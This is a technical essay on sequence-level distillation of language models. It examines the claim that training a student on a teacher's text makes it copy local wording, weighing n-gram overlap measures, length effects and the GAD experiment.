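# Sequence-level distillation of language models and the copying of a teacher's phrasing

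## How a language model learns from another model's answers

Sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD) trains one language model, the student, on text written by another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers use it to get small, cheap models that keep much of a large model's ability. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared SeqKD with their own method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which rewards a student for answers that a second model cannot distinguish from the teacher's. They reported that the SeqKD student shared more short word sequences with the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, than the GAD student did, but scored lower with an AI judge. They concluded that SeqKD overfits to the teacher's local wording.

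The conclusion rests on one figure in one paper. Ye and colleagues also extend it beyond their experiment to supervised fine-tuning in general, which they say "tends to memorize local lexical patterns". This generalization is more plausible because SeqKD and supervised fine-tuning share a loss function and differ only in the source of the training text.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs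 the model again.

In training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on existing text. At each position it receives the true text up to that point, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if that token is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". This is called the cross-entropy loss, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to lower its average. Always supplying the true preceding text instead of the model's own guesses is called teacher forcing, a term unrelated to teacher models.

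Pretraining applies this loss to enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it again to a much smaller collection of prompts, each with an answer that the model ought to give. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The prompt serves as context and adds nothing to the sum.

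The formula is the same whether a paid annotator or a model wrote $y$. If a model wrote it, people call the procedure distillation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this is the colloquial sense of the word. In the older technical sense, the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the four probabilities above belong to a teacher. A student trained to match them can learn that "the" was almost as likely as "all". If the student has only the teacher's finished text, the example contains only "all", and the loss treats "the" the same as the least likely word in the vocabulary. The student can then learn that the two words were close only from other examples in which the teacher writes "the" in a similar place.

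### The method of 2016

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted to shrink machine translation systems, which then needed very large networks to compete. They started from the existing technique, word-level distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next word at each position in a human translation. They objected that this transfers only "local word distributions". A translation system builds each sentence from its own earlier choices, and one wrong word can lead to others, so they wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over complete sentences.

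Written out, that ideal is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SeqKD}} = -\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} q(y \mid x)\, \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all possible output sequences, and $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a whole sequence. A sequence's probability is the product of its next-word probabilities. The sum includes every possible translation and weights each one by the teacher's probability of producing it.

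Nobody can compute this. For English to German, Kim and Rush kept a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which allows about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty words alone. So they replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable output. Finding that output exactly is also intractable, so they approximated it with beam search, a procedure that extends a handful of promising partial translations word by word and drops the weaker ones as it goes. With $\hat{y}$ for the sentence that beam search returns, the loss becomes

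$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SeqKD}} \approx -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is the SFT loss from before, with $\hat{y}$ in place of the human answer. In practice, one trains a teacher, runs beam search with it on every input in the training set, and trains the student on the outputs in the ordinary way. "Sequence-level" refers to the objective that this loss approximates, though the loss itself is computed token by token.

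Kim and Rush conceded that a single sentence "seems like a poor approximation" to such a large distribution. In their experiments, the teacher assigned its chosen output an average of only 1.3% of the total probability for English to German and 2.3% for Thai to English, but the method still worked. The figures below are for English to German, with a teacher of 221 million parameters and a student of 84 million. BLEU scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human one, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the human translations, so lower is better.

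| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability on its own greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

The last row is odd, and it bears on the present dispute. The sequence-level student became far worse at predicting what human translators had written, and at the same time it translated better. Its probability had piled up on a narrow set of outputs. Kim and Rush's hypothesis was that a small network does well to model only the region around the teacher's favourite output, instead of spending its capacity on every possible translation. If they were right, a tight fit to the teacher's preferred phrasing was a benefit in 2016. (There was a practical gain as well: the student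 no longer needed beam search, and with greedy decoding it ran about ten times as fast as the teacher did with it.)

The advantage was less clear on the smaller Thai-English data, where sequence-level training scored higher than word-level training with greedy decoding (12.8 to 11.8) but slightly lower with beam search (13.4 to 13.6). Using both losses together helped the two smallest students, but not the 84-million-parameter one. Kim and Rush inferred from that pattern that word-level distillation passes on "local" knowledge and sequence-level distillation passes on "global" knowledge.

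This is nearly the reverse of the 2025 complaint that sequence-level distillation is the local method. Both claims can be true because Kim and Rush compared SeqKD with word-by-word matching on human text, while Ye and colleagues compared it with a reward for whole answers. But even in 2016 there was little evidence for calling SeqKD "global". Kim and Rush based the description on the observation that two gains partly added up, not on a measurement of the students' phrasing.

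### What has changed since

Almost nobody uses beam search for this any more. It suits translation, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, because the source sentence constrains the output so heavily. For most other tasks people prefer text with some variety in it, and a program gets that by sampling, that is, by drawing each token at random according to its probability. Kim and Rush had mentioned this option in a footnote. Their ideal loss is equal to

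$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is the average of the ordinary training loss over answers drawn from the teacher. A collection of sampled answers therefore estimates the ideal loss directly, where beam search had substituted a different target. In that respect current practice is truer to the 2016 idea than the 2016 experiments were.

The estimate is noisy, however, and it is noisier for chat than for translation, because a request for advice has far more good answers than a German sentence has good English translations. Ye and colleagues collected one GPT-5-Chat answer for each of 200,000 prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations. Each answer is a single draw from many good ones, and the loss weights its accidental word choices and its essential ones equally.

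The other big change is that the student's trainers often can't see the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush built their own teacher, so they could read any probability it produced. Distillation with access to the teacher's token probabilities or internal states is called white-box distillation. The owners of a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude let outsiders send prompts and receive text, and distillation from the text alone is called black-box distillation. Even when the teacher is open, its probabilities are hard to match to the student's if the two models split words into different tokens. SeqKD still works without access to probabilities because its final step needs only the teacher's sentences.

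Sequence-level distillation is still the standard method for the black-box case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, call it the "de facto standard", and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (September 2026) calls it the "dominant paradigm". Both papers introduce competing methods, which leaves no motive to flatter it but some motive to present it as the method to beat. The textbook's chapter on synthetic data (Manning edition) reports that distillation has largely replaced human-written answers in instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage that teaches a model to follow requests. For reasoning models, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, similarly describe early work as typically taking step-by-step solutions from frontier models or automated pipelines.

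The recipe has changed little, as a recent example shows. *AutoMaster* (2026), a November paper on automating this stage of training, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview to work through tasks in search, software engineering and the use of a computer terminal. It then trained students on 512 of the resulting records, applying the cross-entropy loss to everything the teacher had produced: its reasoning, replies and calls to software tools. It sampled from the teacher at a temperature of 1.0 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw, and 1.0 leaves it unchanged, so these were plain draws from the teacher's own distribution, given its instructions.

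Some researchers filter the teacher's answers before training the student on them. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains models to carry out statistical tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 worked analyses, and the researchers kept the 3,851 that were well formed and agreed with the answer key. The student still learns only from the teacher's text, but its target is slightly different from the one in the formula because it imitates only the answers that passed the filter.

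The method plays a smaller part in training the largest models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. The agentic half of its training began with a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on filtered texts from an earlier version of the same model, which taught mainly format, tool syntax and some reasoning habits. Four weeks of reinforcement learning followed, with over 100 million attempts at tasks. Findings about students trained only on teacher text may not carry over to a model with that much further training.

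### Whose text the student trains on

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers rather than learning to copy text it is given. A checking program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

Reinforcement learning of this kind is usually on-policy, meaning that the student trains on text it has just produced. A model's "policy" is its way of choosing what to write next. Training on text from any other source is off-policy, and SeqKD is the clearest example. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) count even an earlier version of the same student as another source, so by their definition Reflection AI's SFT phase was also off-policy. They also distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which means learning from a fixed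 collection of text, whoever wrote it.

Their example is a student that makes a mistake halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's model solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show how to continue after it. On-policy distillation provides this guidance by using what the teacher would write next, given the student's flawed beginning.

With white-box access, trainers can use the teacher's probabilities to grade every token the student wrote. A reward gives less detail. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and learns only that 21 is wrong, not where it made the error. In the black-box case, trainers don't have the teacher's probabilities. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that they must instead extract from the teacher's texts a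 signal that applies to answers the teacher never saw. One approach has the teacher score the student's attempts in words, which means paying for a query each time. GAD trains a second model to do the scoring. Chen and colleagues use a compromise they call semi on-policy, in which they collect the student's answers once, before training, and use them as examples of what to avoid.

The two students that Ye and colleagues compared differed in both their training text and their training objective. One learned to reproduce the teacher's text, while the other trained mostly on text it had generated itself and learned to raise a score. Either difference could plausibly affect how much of the teacher's phrasing a student picks up.

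## N-gram overlap F1 and what changes it

Ye and colleagues compared each student's phrasing with the teacher's by computing "the F1 score of N-gram overlap". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A program lists the n-grams in the student's and teacher's answers to the same prompt, then counts how many appear in both. The score depends heavily on the length of the two answers and on settings that papers often leave out.

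### Counting matches

Let $S$ be the number of n-grams in the student's answer, $T$ the number in the teacher's, and $M$ the number that match. A repeated n-gram counts toward $M$ as many times as it occurs in the text where it appears less often. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced this rule, known as clipping, for machine translation, because a "translation" consisting of "the" seven times would otherwise have all seven words match "The cat is on the mat", instead of only two.

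Precision is the share of the student's n-grams found in the teacher's answer, and recall is the share of the teacher's found in the student's. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies:

$$P = \frac{M}{S}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2M}{S+T}$$

Suppose the teacher writes "the cat sat on the mat" and the student writes "the cat lay on the mat".

| n | Student's n-grams (S) | Teacher's n-grams (T) | Matched (M) | F1 |
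|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three matching pairs are "the cat", "on the" and "the mat", and the one matching triple is "on the mat". Changing one word removes one single-word match, two matching pairs and three matching triples, so a larger n makes the measure much more sensitive to exact phrasing.

### Two older relatives

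BLEU, the translation score from the previous section, uses the same clipped counts. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions $p_n$ for n from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a penalty for short output:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the total length of the translations and $r$ is the total length of the human references. BLEU has no recall term because Papineni and colleagues compared each translation with several human ones. If those were "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the nonsensical "I always invariably perpetually do" would have better recall than any of them. This problem doesn't arise with only one teacher answer per prompt, so F1 can use recall.

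ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. Its basic form, ROUGE-N, measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-S counts the pairs of words that they share in the same order, again with gaps allowed. Lin points out in *ROUGE* (2004) that if gaps are not allowed, ROUGE-S becomes the F-measure of two-word overlap. So for n = 2, the measure in the distillation paper is about twenty years old, and much of what researchers have learned about BLEU and ROUGE applies to it.

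### Length

If the student adds six words to get "the cat lay on the mat because the sun was warm there", the same three pairs still match, but its answer now has eleven pairs instead of five. Precision drops from 3/5 to 3/11, and F1 drops from 0.60 to 6/16, or 0.375. Repeating the student's original sentence instead of adding new words gives the same score, because clipping lets each of the teacher's pairs match only once.

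There is a hard limit here. $M$ can't be larger than the smaller of $S$ and $T$, so

$$F_1 \le \frac{2\min(S,T)}{S+T}$$

If one answer has a third more n-grams than the other, F1 cannot exceed 0.86, even if the longer answer contains the shorter one word for word. If the longer answer has twice as many, the limit is 0.67. This limit matters to the dispute because the GAD student's answers were about a third longer than the teacher's.

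Most real answers score well below this ceiling, though, and then the more useful question is how much of the extra text matches. Suppose the student adds $k$ n-grams, of which $m$ match. The new score is $2(M+m)/(S+T+k)$, which is higher than the old one exactly when

$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If an answer has a pair F1 of 0.20, adding text raises the score when more than one in ten of the added pairs match. A longer answer can therefore score higher or lower, depending on what the added text contains.

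Researchers have observed both effects. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that wrote paragraph-long answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and found that cutting its answers short lowered their ROUGE-L scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined short factual questions and found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether they were right or wrong. These scores are low because length limits the maximum F1. Against a five-word reference, a 100-word answer can score at most 10/105, or about 0.10.

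Length also affects how informative the score is. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, scored pairs of chatbot answers by their BLEU overlap with a reference answer from another model, and checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring answer. BLEU agreed with people's preferences less often when the reference differed more in length from the answers (a correlation of −0.78 across reference models).

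### Settings

The choice of n matters most. Krishna and colleagues measured how many of the single words and word pairs in their system's answers also occurred in the Wikipedia passages it had retrieved for the question. The overlap was 52.3% for single words and 9.0% for pairs. With randomly chosen passages, it was still 38.8% and 3.9%. About three quarters of the single-word overlap was therefore overlap that any two English texts might share, compared with less than half of the pair overlap. Larger values of n filter out more of this background overlap but leave few matches, so one long shared phrase can determine the score.

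Tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into units, can matter nearly as much. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) describes BLEU as a family of measures and scores one translation system's output under several common ways of preparing the text. The scores differed by about one point on average and by as much as 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements that papers report. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an extreme example for a single sentence of glosses, which are written labels for signs and sometimes contain asterisks and other symbols. The sentence gets a BLEU of 25.61 with the scoring program's default tokeniser and 10.18 with tokenisation turned off.

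Counting n-grams in a language model's own tokens can also turn one shared word into several matches. If the tokeniser splits a long technical term into four tokens, and both answers use the term once, that word alone adds three matching pairs of adjacent tokens.

A researcher must also decide how to combine scores across answers. Suppose a test set has two prompts. On the first, both answers have 10 pairs and 8 match, for an F1 of 0.80. On the second, both have 400 pairs and 80 match, for an F1 of 0.20. The average of the two scores is 0.50. Adding up the counts first, as BLEU does, gives 176/820, or 0.21, because most of the pairs come from the long answers. Both methods are acceptable, but a reader needs to know which one produced a given score.

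Sampling temperature changes the score even with the same models. In the four-word example from the previous section, where "all" was the most likely next word at 0.44, two independent draws match 33% of the time. They match 36% of the time at a temperature of 0.8, which Ye and colleagues used, and 45% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, every draw is "all". Lowering the temperature of both models therefore raises the overlap wherever they have the same most likely word and reduces it where they don't.

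Formatting can also raise the score. Chatbots write in markdown, which uses asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings, and if the program counts those symbols as tokens, two answers can match on layout alone. Stock openings and closings have a similar effect, since a student that learns one standard first sentence gains the same few matches on every prompt. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features of their text and found that openings, closings and the use of headings distinguished the models best. Such habits are arguably part of a teacher's phrasing, but a student that has picked up only those has learned something much narrower than the teacher's choice of words. Computing the score with and without them would separate the two.

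To address undisclosed settings, Post introduced SacreBLEU, a program that prints them in a short code next to the score. Ye and colleagues do not specify their tokeniser or averaging method, so other researchers could not be sure of reproducing their overlap scores exactly, even with the same answers.

### What to compare a score with

A pair F1 of 0.25 between a trained student and its teacher is nearly meaningless on its own. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on how alike language models are, makes the general point that "a similarity threshold without a null distribution is not a measurement". The paper uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to re-examine a study that counted pairs of answers as convergent if their similarity exceeded 0.8. That study's comparison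 group was answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from answering the same question.

For distillation, the most obvious baseline is the student's overlap with the teacher before training. Students usually start out as competent chatbots that already share many phrases with the teacher, so only the increase in overlap can be an effect of training.

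The overlap between two of the teacher's answers to the same prompt gives a reference point for high overlap. The teacher samples its words, so it doesn't repeat itself exactly. A student that had copied the teacher's distribution perfectly would overlap with the first answer only as much as the teacher's second answer does.

A student can score a higher overlap with the teacher than the teacher does with itself, without having memorised any particular text, if it consistently uses the teacher's most likely wording. In the four-word example, a second draw from the teacher matches the first 33% of the time, but a student that always writes "all" matches it 44% of the time. Kim and Rush's translation student had narrowed in roughly this way, with its probability concentrated on a few outputs.

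The remaining baseline is an unrelated model of similar quality, which shows how much two good answers overlap when neither model has learned from the other. Qiu and colleagues give rough values for this baseline and for a model compared with itself. They collected 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. Each similarity in the table is 1 minus the distance they reported.

| Answers compared | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
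|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 0.264 | 0.163 |
| Different models, same prompt | 0.178 | 0.061 |
| Random models and prompts | 0.090 | 0.008 |

The range is narrow. By ROUGE-L, a typical model's answer is only 0.086 closer to another of its own answers than to one from a different model. A student that rose from 0.18 to 0.22 would have covered about half that distance, although the raw change looks trivial. To put such changes on a common scale, one can adapt a formula that Qiu and colleagues use for comparing models:

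$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}}{F_{\text{teacher, second answer}} - F_{\text{before}}}$$

Measures that ignore word order separate models even less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models' explanations of statistical problems by the words they used, giving rare words more weight. Average similarity was 0.509 between models from the same developer and 0.481 between models from different developers.

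Comparing the student with an unrelated model is especially important when claiming that a phrase came from the teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small students on the output of five possible teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher. On general instructions, a student of Llama 3 8B had a word similarity of 0.26 with its real teacher and 0.27 with Mixtral, which had not taught it. On news summaries, the real teacher did stand out, at 0.71 against 0.60 for the next closest model, a larger one from the same family. Across all their tests, though, similarity scores identified the teacher barely better than guessing.

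A classifier given the n-grams themselves did far better than chance, and one given part-of-speech patterns usually did better still. So the students did retain traces of their teachers' wording, but a single similarity score doesn't show which n-grams matched.

Krishna and colleagues found an even clearer case of overlap without copying. They gave a version of their system random passages instead of the relevant ones. Its answers still shared 51.2% of their words and 8.5% of their word pairs with the relevant passages, compared with 52.3% and 9.0% for the normal system, which had received those passages.

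### Right answers with low scores and wrong answers with high ones

Suppose a teacher's advice is "take the tablets with food, not on an empty stomach". One student replies "eat something before each dose", which is good advice but shares no words with the teacher's, so its F1 is 0 for every n. Another replies "take the tablets on an empty stomach, not with food", which reverses the advice using exactly the same words, so its single-word F1 is 1.0. Raising n lowers this reply's F1 to 0.67 for word pairs and 0.375 for triples, but both scores are still higher than the correct reply's 0.

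Lin gave a similar example in 2004. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score against the reference "police killed the gunman", since each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference.

*The Illusion of Progress* checked how often this happens with real answers. Three people labelled each of 200 answers to factual questions as right or wrong. Labels derived from ROUGE had an agreement score of 0.142 with theirs, while labels from a language-model judge scored 0.723. The researchers chose many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on an ordinary sample. Krishna and colleagues found the problem in long answers too. Their system scored 24.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. But people comparing the two preferred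 the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

On average, overlap with a good answer is still some indication of quality. Chang and colleagues compared chatbot answers with five reference answers from strong models. People preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time, and the longer answer 65.1% of the time. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

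None of this is a defect if the aim is only to measure phrasing. "Eat something before each dose" shares no wording with the teacher's advice, so a score of 0 is correct. Topic words are a more serious problem for that purpose. Any decent answer about tablets will mention tablets, food and doses, whoever wrote it, and many of those words are already in the question. For example, Krishna and colleagues submitted the question itself, copied five times, as an answer. It scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, ahead of a published question-answering system at 16.1.

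As a correction, they also tried counting only nouns, names and numbers that did not appear in the question. This removes the question's vocabulary and small words such as "the" and "of". Anyone studying a teacher's phrasing would probably want to remove the question's words but keep the small ones, since a habit such as starting sentences with "in other words" consists almost entirely of small words.

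## The experiment behind the claim

Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote their paper to introduce GAD, and most of it compares GAD with SeqKD by judge score. The overlap comparison is one short paragraph with a small figure. To evaluate it, a reader also needs the training settings, the answer lengths and the results on other prompts, which appear elsewhere in the paper.

### Models, prompts and training

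The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, ranked ninth on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard when the team wrote the paper. The 200,000 training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a collection of conversations from the same website. The five students were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. All five were "instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow requests.

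The team held back 500 LMSYS prompts for testing. To see how the students did on less familiar material, it also used 500 prompts from a dataset called Dolly, 252 from SelfInst and 80 from Vicuna. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a score of 50 means it rated the student's answers equal to its own.

Both methods trained the student for three epochs, or passes through the training prompts, which came to about 2,400 updates. SeqKD trained it on the teacher's answers throughout. GAD did so only in the first epoch, as a warmup, and used adversarial training in the other two.

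### How GAD works

During the warmup, a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a single number, $D(y)$, which should be higher for the teacher's answers.

The discriminator's loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that one side wins a comparison. Here the probability that the teacher's answer wins is $\sigma(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}}))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is its negative logarithm. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

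The student's training pushes the same quantity the other way. With $G(x)$ for the student's answer to prompt $x$, the whole procedure is a minimax game:

$$\max_{G}\,\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_{\text{teacher}})}\left[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(G(x))\big)\right]$$

Gradients can't pass back through the random draws that produce a text, so the student has to learn by reinforcement learning, with $D(G(x))$ as the reward. Ye and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers and the discriminator scores them. GRPO then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below its group's average:

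$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. A small penalty limits how far the student moves from a frozen reference model. The discriminator then takes its own training step on eight pairs, each consisting of one student answer and the same teacher answer. In these two epochs, the teacher's text affects the student only through the discriminator's scores.

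Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what an ideal discriminator would reward. With $q$ for the teacher's probability and $p$ for the student's, as before, the ideal score is

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and drops out of the advantages. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the student writes it 20% of the time. A then scores 2.77 points higher than B, and training moves the student towards A.

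This formula does not distinguish local wording from overall style. A discriminator can use anything that separates the two models' answers, including a favourite opening phrase, the use of headings, or length. If the student matched the teacher's distribution exactly, every answer to a prompt would get the same score and the student would have nothing left to learn. SeqKD's loss is also lowest at that point, so in principle both methods lead to the same student, with the same overlap. Any difference between two real students must come from how closely each one matched the teacher and the path its training took.

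Real discriminators are far from ideal, and GRPO can amplify their errors. If four of the eight answers score 2 and four score 0, the advantages are about +1 and −1. They are the same if the scores are 0.02 and 0, although a gap that small may be noise. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* reports that in a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of the groups had a spread of scores less than 15% as wide as the overall spread at that step. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent such narrow spreads, because it only trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above each of the student's.

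GAD's results also depended on the loss function and the size of the discriminator. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, GAD scored 48.9 on the LMSYS test and SeqKD scored 47.5. When Ye and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classification loss, GAD's score fell to 47.9. With a larger discriminator of 7 billion parameters, GAD scored 47.8.

### The overlap result

The overlap analysis covers only one pair of students, both trained from Qwen2.5-14B. Ye and colleagues used n-gram F1 to compare the students' answers to the LMSYS test prompts with GPT-5-Chat's. According to the text, the SeqKD student had the higher overlap but the lower judge score (50.6 against 52.1). The paper doesn't give the F1 values or any error bars, so readers can only estimate the gap from a small plot, which covers n from 1 to 6 on a vertical scale from 0 to 1.

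In the instructions for their code, Ye and colleagues write that GAD's ROUGE-L scores during training "can be lower" than SeqKD's, and that a higher ROUGE-L didn't necessarily mean better results with the judge or with human raters. This suggests that the pattern was not limited to one figure, but they again give no numbers, and ROUGE-L is also sensitive to length.

The paper goes from this result to its conclusion in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

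1. The SeqKD student shares more n-grams with the teacher than the GAD student does.
2. The SeqKD student's answers are worse.
3. The extra overlap is therefore overfitting to local wording, while the GAD student "better captures the teacher's global stylistic characteristics".
4. The cause is the kind of training, so supervised fine-tuning in general tends to memorise local wording.

There is little reason to doubt the two observations at the start, and human raters also mostly preferred GAD's answers. Together, the observations show that the student with more overlap isn't always the better one. But with only two students, the rankings by overlap and by quality must either match or be reversed. One reversal is very weak evidence about how overlap and quality are related in general, and even weaker evidence about whether the overlap did any harm.

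This SeqKD student's score on the LMSYS test prompts rose from 50.0 before training to 50.6, whereas "overfitting" implies that training made it worse on new cases. It gained less than the GAD student, but that could have happened for reasons unrelated to wording.

The paper does not measure "global stylistic characteristics" separately. Length is the only property of whole answers that it reports for every model, and the SeqKD student's answers are much closer in length to the teacher's. The table gives judge scores for the 14-billion-parameter student, with mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

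| Model | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 (329) | 49.8 (149) | 49.7 (189) | 49.9 (379) |
| Student before training | 50.0 (322) | 49.1 (202) | 49.4 (252) | 50.0 (475) |
| SeqKD student | 50.6 (319) | 48.2 (151) | 49.4 (200) | 49.7 (403) |
| GAD student | 52.1 (439) | 50.4 (263) | 51.1 (284) | 51.6 (500) |

Extending the claim to supervised fine-tuning in general raises a different problem. Ye and colleagues cite two earlier papers comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but their own experiment doesn't cleanly compare the two, because the GAD student also had an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the same teacher answers. The experiment therefore compares fine-tuning alone with less fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. When the team skipped the fine-tuning epoch for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, its LMSYS score fell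 from 50.8 to 49.7, which was still above SeqKD's 49.2.

### Longer answers lower the score

The GAD student's LMSYS answers averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 319 for the SeqKD student. If every answer had its model's average length, the highest possible F1 would be about 0.98 for SeqKD and 0.86 for GAD. Real scores are well below these limits, so a more useful calculation assumes that both students matched the same number of the teacher's n-grams. F1 is $2M/(S+T)$, and the GAD student's would be lower by a factor of

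$$\frac{319+329}{439+329} \approx 0.84$$

That is a reduction of about 16%, with no difference at all in how much of the teacher's wording the two students reproduced.

These figures only illustrate the effect, because averages hide differences between prompts. Suppose the teacher writes 300 tokens on each of two prompts, and a student writes 150 on one and 450 on the other. Their average lengths are identical, but the student's F1 can be at most 0.67 on the first prompt and 0.80 on the second. The calculation also assumes that none of the GAD student's extra text matched the teacher's. At a pair F1 of 0.20, the GAD student would equal the other student's score if about one in ten of its 120 additional pairs matched. Length could therefore explain all, part or none of the gap in the figure.

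Length may also have affected the judge, since its instructions list "level of detail" among the criteria. If so, longer answers would raise the judge score and lower the overlap, which would produce the pattern Ye and colleagues reported even if the two students had picked up the teacher's phrasing equally well.

They could test this with data they already have by reporting precision and recall separately. Extra length can't lower recall, so if the GAD student had lower recall despite writing a third more text, that would be good evidence that it used less of the teacher's wording. Comparing F1 across values of n would also help. If both students had the same number of matches, extra length would lower F1 by the same proportion for every n, whereas a difference in copied phrases should show up more strongly for long n-grams than for single words.

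Another option is to repeat the analysis with a different student. Of the five students, the 14-billion-parameter model had the longest GAD answers on LMSYS, but only slightly. For the smallest Llama model, GAD's answers averaged 372 tokens and SeqKD's 329. If both had the same number of matches, the extra length would lower GAD's F1 by only about 6%, so a large gap in that pair would be much harder to attribute to length.

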